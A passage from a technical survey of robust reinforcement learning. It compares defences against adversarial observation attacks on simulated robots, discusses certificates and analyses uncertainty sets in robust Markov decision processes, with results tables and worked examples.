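| Walker2d, penalty | 4,487 | 4,867 | 4,875 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant, ordinary | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, penalty | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,805 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
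| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, penalty | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,589 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The learned attacker reduced the returns of the policies trained with the penalty by 71 percent on Hopper and 41 percent on Ant, although these policies would look almost invulnerable if tested only with the critic attack. It made the ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah policies run backwards, which earns a negative return. The HalfCheetah policy trained with the penalty lost only 17 percent to this attack, but its undisturbed return was already half that of the ordinary policy.

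### Alternating training

The learned attacker can also be used in training. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) updates the policy and the attacker in turn, as RARL does. The next table gives the undisturbed return, followed by the lowest return under any of the six attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried.

| Defence | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
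| None | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| Penalty | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| ATLA without memory | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,766 → 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

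Memory helped on every robot, and combining all three elements gave the highest return under attack on each one. The combination also reduced undisturbed return less than the penalty alone did on Ant and HalfCheetah. This is probably because the defences address different weaknesses. The penalty keeps the network from responding erratically to tiny changes in its input, while the attacker exposes plans that leave no room for error, such as a route along the edge of a trap.

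A policy trained in this way may still adapt to its particular attacker, as the protagonists did in the swapping experiment of Vinitsky and colleagues. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) found signs of this in ATLA. It introduced a different learned attacker, PA-AD, which first chooses how to change the policy's action and then looks for a false reading that causes the change. This makes the search easier, because Ant's state has 111 components but the robot has only eight motors. Policies trained against PA-AD did much better under PA-AD attacks than policies trained against ATLA's attacker, and only slightly worse under the older attacks.

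### Attacks that change slowly

All of these attackers may choose a completely new error at every step. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023), Liang, Sun and colleagues object that real errors tend to persist, as a wind from the southeast rarely turns northwest a moment later. They keep each error within ε and also limit its change from the previous error to ε̄, which they usually set to ε/5. With ε = 0.15, an error in one component then needs at least ten steps to swing from one extreme to the other.

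Every attack that obeys both limits also obeys the first alone, so adding the second limit cannot make the true worst case worse. Yet in practice, the slower attacks that obeyed both limits were often more damaging. Liang and colleagues showed this on WocaR, a 2022 defence that trains a policy to prefer actions with a good estimated worst-case value. The policy's return rose as they relaxed the second limit beyond 0.02, although a looser limit only gives the attacker more options. The attackers with more freedom had evidently failed to find the more harmful, steady errors. A steady error in one direction tended to make the robot fall to that side, whereas alternating errors partly cancel.

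Their defence, GRAD, keeps a collection of policies and a collection of attackers. In each round it plays every policy against every attacker and works out how each side should mix its members in the resulting game. It then trains a new policy against the mixture of attackers and a new attacker against the mixture of policies, and adds both to the collections. With finitely many actions and steps, only finitely many deterministic policies exist, so the process must end near an equilibrium if each new member is close to the best reply. The proof does not cover the robots, because their actions are continuous.

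Under slowly changing attacks on observations, GRAD's average return was 45 percent higher than the strongest alternative's. One alternative had also trained against slow attacks, so such training cannot fully explain GRAD's lead. In another test, where the second limit applied to the average error over the past ten steps, GRAD's return on the simulated humanoid was 2,736, compared with 2,017 for WocaR and 1,573 for alternating training with PA-AD. On HalfCheetah, its lead over WocaR was much smaller, 4,439 to 4,228.

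Part of GRAD's lead may come from longer training, since it trained for 10 million steps on the smaller robots, while the alternating methods trained for 2 million. Its robustness was also uneven against disturbances unlike the attacks used in its training. When Liang and colleagues restricted the range of an actuator in HalfCheetah's back, GRAD's return fell from 6,047 to 1,369, though two methods designed for errors in the dynamics did even worse.

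### Switching between policies after deployment

If nobody knows which attack will come, a single policy has to compromise between the possible attacks. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, instead prepare several policies and choose among them after deployment, using the reward from each episode. They measure performance by regret, the total shortfall in reward relative to the policy that would have earned the most against the attacks that occurred.

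If regret is measured against the best of all possible policies, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero at a practical rate, even when the attacker has only two readings to choose from in each state. The proof uses an example in which the attacker makes the agent confuse states with very different rewards and dynamics, which may not be possible with small errors in a robot's sensors.

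The method therefore restricts the comparison to a small set of policies. Suppose a fast policy earns 10 undisturbed and 2 under attack, and a careful one earns 7 and 6. A third policy that earns 8 and 3.9 is unnecessary, because an even mix of the first two earns 8.5 and 4. Liu and colleagues call such a policy dominated, and their training algorithm searches for policies that no mixture of the others can match. After deployment, the method runs one policy per episode and credits it with its reward divided by the probability of having chosen it, which corrects for some policies being chosen less often. It then chooses policies with more credit more often. In the example, a maximin designer would always use the careful policy, whereas this method would shift toward the fast one if no attack came.

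For N policies and T episodes, the average regret relative to the best policy in the set is at most

2H √(N log N/T),

where H is the greatest possible reward in one episode. With five policies, the bound falls to a tenth of H only after about 3,200 episodes. The set itself may also lack a good reply to an unexpected attack, and that shortfall does not shrink with time. Liu and colleagues show that some problems need a large set to avoid it, and a larger set takes longer to search. Adapting in this way suits a system that repeats a task often and can afford some bad episodes. It cannot protect the first episode of a new attack.

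### Eight defences against thousands of attackers

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues ran a much larger test, comparing eight defences that add a robustness term to the training objective. Three are older methods: the smoothness penalty, WocaR, and Radial, which trains against the least favourable action probabilities that a false reading could produce. Two more add the smoothness penalty to WocaR and to Radial respectively. Andam and colleagues prove that each combination corresponds to an upper bound on the loss under attack, which helps explain why earlier researchers found such combinations effective.

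The remaining three defences, called RaC, adjust the weight of the robustness term during training. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial let the designer set a tolerance η, the fraction of return that the policy may lose. The weight rises if the estimated loss exceeds η and falls otherwise. RaC-Mono, which is closest to WocaR, instead requires that the worst-case return never decrease from one update to the next.

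For each defence and robot, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers with different settings: 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 of the type used in ATLA and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers. The table gives the undisturbed return and then the lowest return across the three types.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
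| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Radial with penalty | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| WocaR | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR with penalty | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |

A high undisturbed return did not reliably indicate robustness. WocaR had the highest undisturbed return on Walker2d but kept only 3 percent of it under attack. Adding the penalty raised the returns of WocaR and Radial under attack on all three robots, while WocaR's undisturbed return fell on each. RaC-SA had the highest return under attack on HalfCheetah, and RaC-Radial had the highest on Hopper and Walker2d. On Hopper, even the best defence lost 43 percent of its return.

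The most harmful type of attacker also differed between policies. Against RaC-Mono on Walker2d, the best Robust Sarsa attacker reduced the return to 2,667, while the best PA-AD attacker reduced it to 1,603. Against RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah, ATLA did the most damage, reducing the return to 3,728, compared with 4,681 for Robust Sarsa. Testing with only Robust Sarsa would have overestimated both policies' returns under attack by about 1,000.

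The tolerance η did not guarantee a limit on losses. RaC-SA trained on Hopper with η = 20 percent but lost 53 percent, because the program omits some terms of the theoretical bound and estimates others from the states it visits. A stricter tolerance did not always help. Under Robust Sarsa attacks on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 4,680 with η = 20 percent and 888 with η = 10 percent.

These figures describe the best policy each method produced, not a typical one. Andam and colleagues chose the reported policies partly by their returns under attack, while Zhang and colleagues reported the policy with median robustness out of 21. Even with that advantage, the penalty on Walker2d ended at 401, compared with 2,908 in the 2021 test at the same ε. The two studies trained different policies, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference. Tests on this scale also take a lot of computation.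 Training a policy took two to three hours, but attacking it took about 1,400 processor-hours.

### Different limits for different readings

All of these studies apply the same ε to every component of the reading, but errors in different components can have very different effects. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, from November 2026, adds a constant error of 0.4 to one component at a time for an ordinary Hopper policy with an undisturbed return of 3,548. An error in the torso's angle barely changed the return (3,584). The same error in the torso's height reduced it to 1,094, and in the torso's angular velocity to 415.

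The paper therefore computes a separate limit for each reading in each state. The designer chooses β, the greatest acceptable loss of discounted return, and the method looks for the largest limits that respect it. The approximate solution for reading i is

rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|)/Mᵢ(s),

where gᵢ measures how quickly the policy's choice of action gets worse as the reading shifts, and Mᵢ how sharply that effect grows. The constant κ is the same for all readings and states, and increases with β. The policy thus has to tolerate large errors where they do little harm and only small ones where they do a lot.

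The next table shows the largest loss of discounted return on HalfCheetah under four kinds of attack. The undisturbed returns were between 331 and 422.

| Training method | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 | β = 20 | β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 321.2 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| Penalty | 0.6 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 22.4 |
| ATLA | 32.6 | 171.9 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
| WocaR | 6.6 | 30.5 | 19.9 | 44.4 |

The same ε harms one policy slightly and another severely, whereas β predicts the loss fairly well. Over 48 combinations of robot, training method and β, the largest observed loss stayed within β in 77 percent of cases. In some of the others, it far exceeded β. With β = 40, for example, the policy trained with the penalty lost 128 on Walker2d.

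Discounting also hides much of the damage. On Hopper with β = 40, the policy trained with the penalty lost at most 31 in discounted return, but its total reward per episode dropped from 3,203 to 1,198 under PA-AD. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return hardly changes if the robot falls after 300 steps.

The new sets show which errors a finished policy can tolerate, but not which errors its sensors are likely to make. If a policy is very sensitive to one reading, the set allows only small errors in that reading, even if it comes from the least reliable sensor. The paper uses the sets only to test policies and leaves training with them to future work. For training, a designer would also need limits based on the sensors' actual errors. Otherwise, the policy would train with the smallest errors in the readings to which it is most sensitive.

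### What attacks and certificates can prove

An attack shows that the worst-case return is no higher than the return it leaves, and a certificate proves that the return cannot fall below some value. For any ball of readings,

certified return ≤ worst-case return ≤ lowest return under any attack tried.

Apart from sampling error, trying more attacks can only lower the upper bound. Surviving 2,328 attackers is better evidence than surviving six, but all of them belonged to three types and may miss the same weakness, just as the freer attackers missed the steady errors.

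A program computes a certificate by bounding the output of a neural network. It passes the whole range of possible readings through the network, layer by layer, and keeps a range that is certain to contain every possible result. If the chosen action has the highest score throughout that range, no reading in the ball can change that action. These ranges are often too wide, so a certificate can fail even when no attack exists. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and two neurons both compute x, the simplest version of this method puts their difference between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always zero.

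Zhang and colleagues computed such certificates for video games in 2020, allowing each pixel to change by 1/255, a single step of brightness. Attacks within this limit lowered an ordinary Pong player's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible. Players trained with two versions of the smoothness penalty both still scored 21 under attack, so attacks alone could not distinguish them. For the player trained with upper bounds on the network's output, the program certified every action in the test games, so no attack within the limit could have changed those games. For the player trained by gradient search, it could not certify any action.

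Pong is unusually favourable. The program certified 98.4 percent of the actions in BankHeist and 47.5 percent in RoadRunner. Even a few uncertified actions prevent a certificate for the return, because a different action leads to states that the recorded game never visited. If the policy could take either of two actions at 16 steps of a 1,000-step game, the program might have to check 65,536 different games. Randomized smoothing avoids this by adding random noise to the readings and proving a lower bound on the return of the resulting policy. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* points out that this bound applies to the policy with the noise, not to the original one.

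A certificate covers only errors within the perturbation ball it was proved for. For example, a proof for changes of one brightness step does not cover a smear on the lens, and a proof for Hopper at ε = 0.075 would not cover an error of 0.4 in one velocity sensor.

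## Linking disturbances across states and time, and adapting to them

The motion of a pendulum depends on its mass and the length of its rod. A designer who knows neither exactly can give a range for each and train a controller against the worst values. But Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues point out in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) that rectangularity lets the adversary pick a new mass and length at every step. The adversary can make the pendulum heavy while the motor lifts it and light a moment later, when its weight would help. A real pendulum's mass and length stay fixed, or drift slowly as the rod wears and stretches.

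Like the planner that detoured around the two junctions, a controller trained against such changes gives up return to guard against something that can't happen. One remedy is to remove the impossible combinations from the uncertainty set but keep the full range of each parameter, so that training still covers every plausible mass and length. However, this breaks rectangularity, which most of the fast algorithms for robust planning depend on.

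### A budget of deviations

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) keeps a rectangular set but limits the number of states in which the adversary may depart from the nominal kernel. Grand-Clément describes a version in which the adversary acts as the system runs. At each step, it either keeps the nominal probabilities or uses one of k permitted deviations to replace them with others from the set.

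In the earlier 20-step chain, an adversary that could lower every step's success probability from 0.99 to 0.94 reduced the chance of completing the chain to 0.29. If the adversary can lower the probability of only one step, the chance is 0.99¹⁹ × 0.94, or 0.78, and if it can lower five, the chance is 0.63. The robust planner had abandoned this task, worth 10, for a two-step task worth 6, but it keeps the longer task when the adversary is limited to eight or fewer steps.

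To plan against such an adversary, the algorithm adds the number of remaining deviations j to the state:

v(s, j) = maxₐ min{ E₀[r + γv(s′, j)], min over p in 𝒫ₛₐ of Eₚ[r + γv(s′, j − 1)] }.

Here E₀ is the expectation under the nominal kernel and Eₚ is the expectation under p. When j reaches zero, only the nominal term remains. The new problem is an ordinary rectangular problem with k + 1 times as many states as the original.

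The resulting policy depends on j, so using it requires knowing how many deviations the adversary has already used. A robot observes the state it reaches, but not the transition probabilities. A successful step is almost as likely at 0.94 as at 0.99, so it gives the robot hardly any information about whether the adversary intervened. (The figures for the chain still hold, because the planner makes its only choice at the start.) Grand-Clément notes that the planner could infer a deviation if it led to a state that the nominal kernel rules out. A budget therefore suits visible events, such as breakdowns, better than small shifts in probability.

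K-rectangular sets generalize this idea to tasks with a fixed end in which the system visits each state at most once. The planner again observes the transition probabilities the adversary has chosen so far, and those choices may limit what the adversary can do later. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, the adversary has one of at most k possible sets of options, depending on its past choices. An s-rectangular set has k = 1 because past choices restrict nothing, and a budget of K deviations gives k = K + 1. The algorithm adds a label for the current set of options to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k.

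For some sets, k is large or infinite. In the two-junction example, the vehicle passed the first junction with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Each choice of p at the first junction leaves a different single option at the second, so no finite k is enough. If p had only three possible values, k would be 4: one set of options for each value, plus the full set that applies before the adversary chooses. A union of ten rectangular sets can require a k of up to 1,023, because the planner must track which of the ten are still possible. Grand-Clément adds that no one has a clear way to extend the method to tasks without a fixed end.

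### Shared causes

Goyal and Grand-Clement link states through the causes they have in common. In their factor-based sets, also called r-rectangular, every transition is a mixture of r distributions over next states, called factors:

P(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ uₛₐ(i) wᵢ(s′).

The designer fixes the weights uₛₐ(i), and the adversary picks each factor wᵢ from that factor's set 𝒲ᵢ, independently of the other factors. In the smallest example, two states share a single factor, so the adversary must give both the same transition distribution.

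Goyal and Grand-Clement proved that some optimal policy for such a set is deterministic and that a form of robust value iteration finds it. Their factor-based policies for the machine and the patient were also less cautious than their s-rectangular ones. A later result rules out the links between states as the reason.

Suppose that rewards do not depend on the next state. The worst-case expected value of the next state is then

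Σᵢ uₛₐ(i) × ( min over wᵢ in 𝒲ᵢ of Σₛ′ wᵢ(s′)v(s′) ).

Neither s nor a appears inside the minimum, so the same choice of factors is worst for every state. An adversary that could choose separately in each state would therefore do no more harm. Grand-Clément proves that every policy has the same worst-case return over a factor-based set as over its rectangular extension, the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it.

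Rewards in Goyal and Grand-Clement's model depend only on the state and action, so the result applies to their experiments. Their two kinds of policy differed because the two sets allowed different changes within each state. An (s,a)-rectangular set that allowed the same changes as the factor-based one would have led to the same policies, whether cautious or not.

For the same reason, no factor-based set can describe the two junctions exactly. If one did, the worst-case chance of passing both would equal 0.04, as it does under the rectangular set, but the true value is 0.16.

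If rewards do depend on the next state, the links matter, but computing the worst case becomes NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément, who credits ChatGPT with finding the proof, shows this with a network of people, some of whom know each other. At each step the system moves to a person drawn from a distribution w. The planner receives 1 unless this person and the previous one are different people who know each other. With γ = ½, the return is the probability that two draws from w give either the same person or two people who don't know each other. The adversary minimizes this by spreading w evenly over the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. If that group has m people, the return is 1/m, the chance of drawing the same person twice. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also find the size of the largest such group, which is a classic NP-hard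 problem.

### Which linked sets remain tractable

With unrestricted rewards, the robust Bellman equation is reliable only for s-rectangular sets. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) shows that when rewards do not depend on the next state, the equation gives correct worst-case returns for exactly the sets in which, for every policy and every list of state values, a single kernel is worst in all states at once. Factor-based sets meet this condition. So do sets in which the adversary also chooses the weights, within separate limits for each state and action, and sets that are factor-based in some states and s-rectangular in the rest.

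But if one kernel is worst everywhere, an adversary choosing separately in each state could do no more damage, so the set is exactly as conservative as its s-rectangular extension. "Non-rectangularity appears useless", the three researchers conclude about such sets. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), researchers introduced non-rectangular sets to overcome the conservativeness of rectangular ones, which makes this result awkward. Whenever links between states do make the worst case milder, the robust Bellman equation over the original states gives the wrong answer. Deviation budgets avoid this problem only by enlarging the state, which requires the planner to observe the adversary's past choices.

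Without the Bellman equation, a planner must compute worst-case returns another way, and computing them is NP-hard in general, as in the example of the towns and roads. Approximating them does not help much. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), no algorithm can reach any desired accuracy in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size and the number of correct digits, unless P = NP.

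Some particular sets are easier. One places a single limit on the total change over all states and actions:

Σ |P(s, a, s′) − P̄(s, a, s′)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over every s, a and s′. The adversary may spend the whole allowance in one state or spread it over many. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result does not apply to this kind of set. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets*, give the first polynomial-time algorithm for computing a policy's worst-case return under such an L1 limit. They use the fact that each way of dividing the allowance among the state-action pairs gives an (s,a)-rectangular set, so the full set is a union of infinitely many rectangular ones.

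In the chain of 20 steps, lowering one success probability by 0.05 uses 0.1 of the allowance, because the failure probability rises by the same amount. With a total allowance of 0.1, the adversary does slightly better by lowering one step's success probability by 0.05, which leaves a 0.7766 chance of completing the chain, than by lowering all 20 by 0.0025, which leaves 0.7776. The guarantee is the same 0.78 as with one deviation, but the planner does not have to observe anything about the adversary. The polynomial-time algorithm only evaluates a given policy, and finding the best policy is a separate problem.

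For other linked sets, researchers use gradient methods, which adjust the policy and the adversary's kernel in small steps. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) cites a 2025 method for long-run average reward whose number of iterations grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 16 times as many iterations.

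### Limiting how fast a parameter can move

Even when the uncertainty set links the states, an adversary that can choose a new kernel at every step can reduce the return more than one that must keep the same kernel. In an example by Grand-Clément, a system has two states, X and Y, and earns a reward of 1 each time it stays in the same state. One kernel sends both states to X, another sends both to Y, and the uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the two. With γ = 0.9, the return is at least 4.99 under any fixed mixture. An adversary that alternates between the two kernels can reduce it to zero by making the system change states at every step.

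Limiting how fast the transition kernel can change is not enough either, because in an (s,a)-rectangular set a fixed kernel can do as much harm as a changing one. For example, a floor's friction can differ from spot to spot while staying constant at each spot. To exclude this case, the designer has to require a single friction value everywhere and also limit how fast that value can change.

Zouitine and colleagues do both. They describe the kernel by a parameter vector ψ that applies in every state, such as the mass and length of the pendulum, and require ‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L. The adversary's options now depend on the current value of ψ, so ψ becomes part of the state. The Bellman update is

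v(s, ψ) = max over π of min over ‖b‖ ≤ L of E[ r(s, a) + γv(s′, ψ + b) ],

where π is the distribution over actions in the current state, b is the adversary's change to the parameters, and s′ follows the kernel with parameters ψ + b. Each sweep shrinks the errors by the factor γ, as in ordinary value iteration.

At the two junctions, ψ is just the number p. Suppose that p can change by at most 0.1 from one junction to the next. The adversary does the most damage by setting p to 0.2 at the first junction and 0.3 at the second, where the vehicle then passes with probability 0.7. The chance of passing both is 0.14, compared with 0.16 if p cannot change and 0.04 if it can change freely. The detour succeeds with probability 0.1, so the planner now correctly prefers the junctions, as it would for any limit on the change below 0.3. If the vehicle also knows that p is 0.5 just before it reaches the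 first junction, the guaranteed chance of passing both rises to 0.18.

A policy that uses ψ must observe it, which is often impossible. Zouitine and colleagues therefore test three variants. The Oracle policy receives the true parameters. The Stacked policy receives the previous state and action, which may let it infer something about them. The Vanilla policy receives only the current state.

Their convergence proof covers only the Oracle variant. For the other two, they prove that the robust return can change by at most

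γL_P/(1 − γ)² + L_r/(1 − γ)

per step, where L_P and L_r limit how much the kernel (in L1 distance) and the rewards can change in one step. With γ = 0.99, L_P = 0.001 and rewards that do not change, this comes to 9.9 per step. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so after 11 steps the bound excludes nothing.

### Results on simulated robots

The experiments used five simulated robots, each with three uncertain physical parameters. Zouitine and colleagues rescaled every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and trained with L = 0.001, so a parameter needs at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. They added the speed limit to RARL and to M2TD3, a 2022 method that trains a policy against the worst parameter values. They also tested domain randomization, which trains for the average over random parameter values.

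The next table scales scores so that ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3 without a speed limit gets 1. In the first test, a newly trained adversary changed the parameters slowly. The other two tests ran each policy on 1,000 fixed combinations of parameters and recorded the worst and the average result. All figures are averages over the five robots.

| Training method | Slow changes, worst case | Fixed parameters, worst case | Fixed parameters, average |
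|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3, parameters known | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| M2TD3 with speed limit, Vanilla | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3 with speed limit, Stacked | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| M2TD3 with speed limit, Oracle | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| RARL with speed limit, Vanilla | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
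| RARL with speed limit, Stacked | 1.78 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| RARL with speed limit, Oracle | 2.54 | 0.86 | 2.66 |

The speed limit alone raised M2TD3's score under slow changes from 1.00 to 2.90. Giving M2TD3 the true parameters without a speed limit raised the score only to 1.39, so most of the improvement came from training against a more realistic adversary. Average performance on fixed parameters rose by a similar amount, which fits the argument that the original adversary made the policies too cautious.

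The results for individual robots are less impressive than the averages. The Vanilla version of M2TD3 scored 5.16 on Hopper and 4.02 on the humanoid under slow changes, but only 1.52 on Ant, where domain randomization scored 1.58. The Vanilla version of RARL did no better overall than domain randomization.

The speed limit also weakened protection against the worst fixed parameters on some robots. On Ant, the Vanilla version of M2TD3 scored −0.06 in that test, no better than ordinary training, whereas M2TD3 without the limit scores 1 by definition. A parameter that never moves satisfies every speed limit, but the update finds the best policy for each starting value of ψ without giving extra weight to the worst one. A policy that cannot observe ψ has to compromise among the starting values it meets in training, and may sacrifice performance on the rare bad ones.

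Zouitine and colleagues also tested the policies on random changes with L = 0.1, a hundred times the training limit, and theirs still did better than those from standard methods. Random changes partly cancel, however, so this test is milder than an adversary moving at the same speed would be. (GRAD, the defence against slowly changing attacks, limits the speed of small errors around one nominal model, whereas these parameters can range far from their nominal values.)

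### Learning which kernel is the true one

A policy also has time to learn about a disturbance that persists. Grand-Clément shows this with a version of the three-state example in which p is either 0 or 1 and never changes. If p = 1, action a₁ always leads to the good state G and a₂ to the bad state B, and if p = 0, the reverse happens. Among policies that depend only on the current state, the best still chooses each action with equal probability at every visit to s₀ and earns 2.37.

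A policy with memory needs to toss the coin only once. If a₁ leads to G or a₂ leads to B, then p must be 1, and the policy takes a₁ from then on. Otherwise it takes a₂ from then on. It reaches G half the time on the first visit and always afterwards, so with γ = 0.9 its return is

γ( ½ + γ²/(1 − γ²) ) = 4.29,

whichever value p has. A planner that knew p from the start would earn 4.74. The policy therefore recovers most of the cost of not knowing p, although the uncertainty set is as wide as before.

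Learning can also help when the unknown number may take any value between 0 and 1. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the next state is X with probability p and Y otherwise, whatever the current state and action, and the rewards depend on how well the action anticipates the next state. In the worst case, the best policy without memory loses an average of ⅓ per step. A policy that observes which state comes up once, and from then on assumes that state is the more likely one, loses only ¼ per step after the first two steps.

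One observation is usually not enough to identify the true model. Suppose that p in the three-state example is either 0.8 or 0.3. The coin toss again earns 2.37. After ten visits to s₀, a policy can tell the two values apart with less than a 5 percent chance of error by counting how often the outcome favored a₁. But ten visits take 20 steps, and at γ = 0.9 rewards from then on have only 12 percent of their original weight. A policy that tosses the coin for ten visits and then commits to the better action guarantees 2.47, a gain of only 4 percent. At γ = 0.99, the same policy guarantees 32.2, compared with 24.9 for the coin toss.

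Reward lost while learning need not lower the long-run average reward. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses this fact for an adversary that picks one kernel and keeps it. If a learning algorithm's regret against the best policy for the true kernel grows more slowly than the number of steps, whichever kernel in the set is the true one, its average regret shrinks to zero. The paper shows how to turn any such algorithm into an optimal robust policy, without assuming rectangularity. The result requires that such an algorithm exist, which rules out problems where an early mistake can be permanent, such as a walking robot that may be unable to try again after falling while testing the floor's friction.

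According to Grand-Clément, finding the policy with memory that has the highest worst-case discounted return is NP-hard in general, even with only two kernels. Evaluating a given policy without memory is easy in that case, since the planner only has to compute its return under each kernel.

### Inferring parameters from recent motion

A robot's policy can try to do the same with physical parameters. For a pendulum with all its mass m at the end of a light rod of length l and no friction, the angular acceleration is

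−(g/l) sin θ + u/(ml²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle from the vertical and u is the motor's torque. If the motor is off, the mass has no effect, so a controller that only watches the pendulum swing can learn the length but never the mass. With the motor on, one measured acceleration gives one equation with two unknowns. The controller therefore needs at least two transitions under different conditions, and it may have to apply a torque just to learn something.

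Zouitine and colleagues' Stacked policy receives a single past transition, which they acknowledge may not be enough to identify the parameters. Under slow changes, the extra input raised RARL's score from 1.46 to 1.78, about 30 percent of the way to the Oracle's 2.54, but lowered M2TD3's from 2.90 to 2.10. M2TD3's drop came entirely from the humanoid, where its score fell from 4.02 to −1.42. Its average over the other four robots rose from 2.62 to 2.98. Scores on the humanoid varied widely between runs, and its body is by far the most complicated of the five, so the additional inputs may have made it harder to train.

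Inferring the parameters can help no more than knowing them would. For M2TD3 with a speed limit, even the Oracle scored only 0.17 more than the Vanilla policy. A single cautious policy evidently handled most parameter values nearly as well as one tailored to each, so a better estimate would have added little.

### When the disturbance changes too quickly

A policy that relies on what it has learned can do worse than one that learns nothing. In the version of the three-state example where p is 0 or 1, suppose that p switches to the other value just after the first visit to s₀ and then stays there. The policy that guaranteed 4.29 has committed to the wrong action and earns 0.45, while the coin toss still earns 2.37.

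It is safer to keep updating, so that each outcome determines the next action. If p switches at random with probability q between visits, such a policy reaches G with probability 1 − q on every visit after the first, and its return is

0.9 × ( 0.5 + 4.26(1 − q) ).

With q = 0.1, this is 3.90. At q = 0.5 it falls to 2.37, because the last outcome no longer helps predict the next one, and the policy does no better than the coin toss. An adversary that switches p at every visit reduces it to 0.45. Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary can choose p again at each visit, no policy with memory can guarantee more than the coin toss.

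The limit is stricter when observations are noisy. A policy needs about ten visits to tell reliably whether p is 0.8 or 0.3, so p has to stay the same for well over 20 steps for that knowledge to help much. Training an adaptive policy therefore requires estimating how quickly conditions change as well as how much they can change.

A speed limit describes abrupt changes poorly. When a robot arm picks up a box, the load jumps from zero to the weight of the box in a single step. L must be at least as large as this jump, but then the adversary can change the load by that much at every step. A deviation budget fits this case better because it permits a few changes of any size. The usual difficulty of observing the adversary doesn't arise here, since the robot can detect when it has picked something up.

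## Softer objectives and adversaries of adjusted strength

A speed limit or a deviation budget removes implausible kernels from the uncertainty set, but the planner still optimizes only for the worst kernel that remains. Another remedy keeps the set broad but also gives weight to kernels other than the worst.

Suppose a delivery robot may find the floor dry, wet or icy, and its designer must choose one of three policies. The dry floor is the nominal model. The designer estimates a 70 percent chance that the floor is dry, 20 percent that it is wet and 10 percent that it is icy, and expects it to stay the same throughout a task. The table gives each policy's return on each floor, then its score under six criteria.

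| | Fast | Moderate | Slow | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on a dry floor (70%) | 10 | 8 | 5 | Fast |
| Return on a wet floor (20%) | 5 | 7 | 5 | Moderate |
| Return on an icy floor (10%) | 0 | 1 | 4 | Slow |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 | 4 | Slow |
| Average | 8.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 | Fast |
| Half nominal, half worst case | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Fast |
| 10th percentile | 5 | 7 | 5 | Moderate |
| Average over the worst 20% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Slow |
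| Largest regret (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 5 | Moderate |

A maximin planner takes the slow policy and gives up half of the return on a dry floor.

### Averaging over the set

The simplest alternative is to maximize the average return,

max over π of E[ R(π, P) ], with P drawn from ω,

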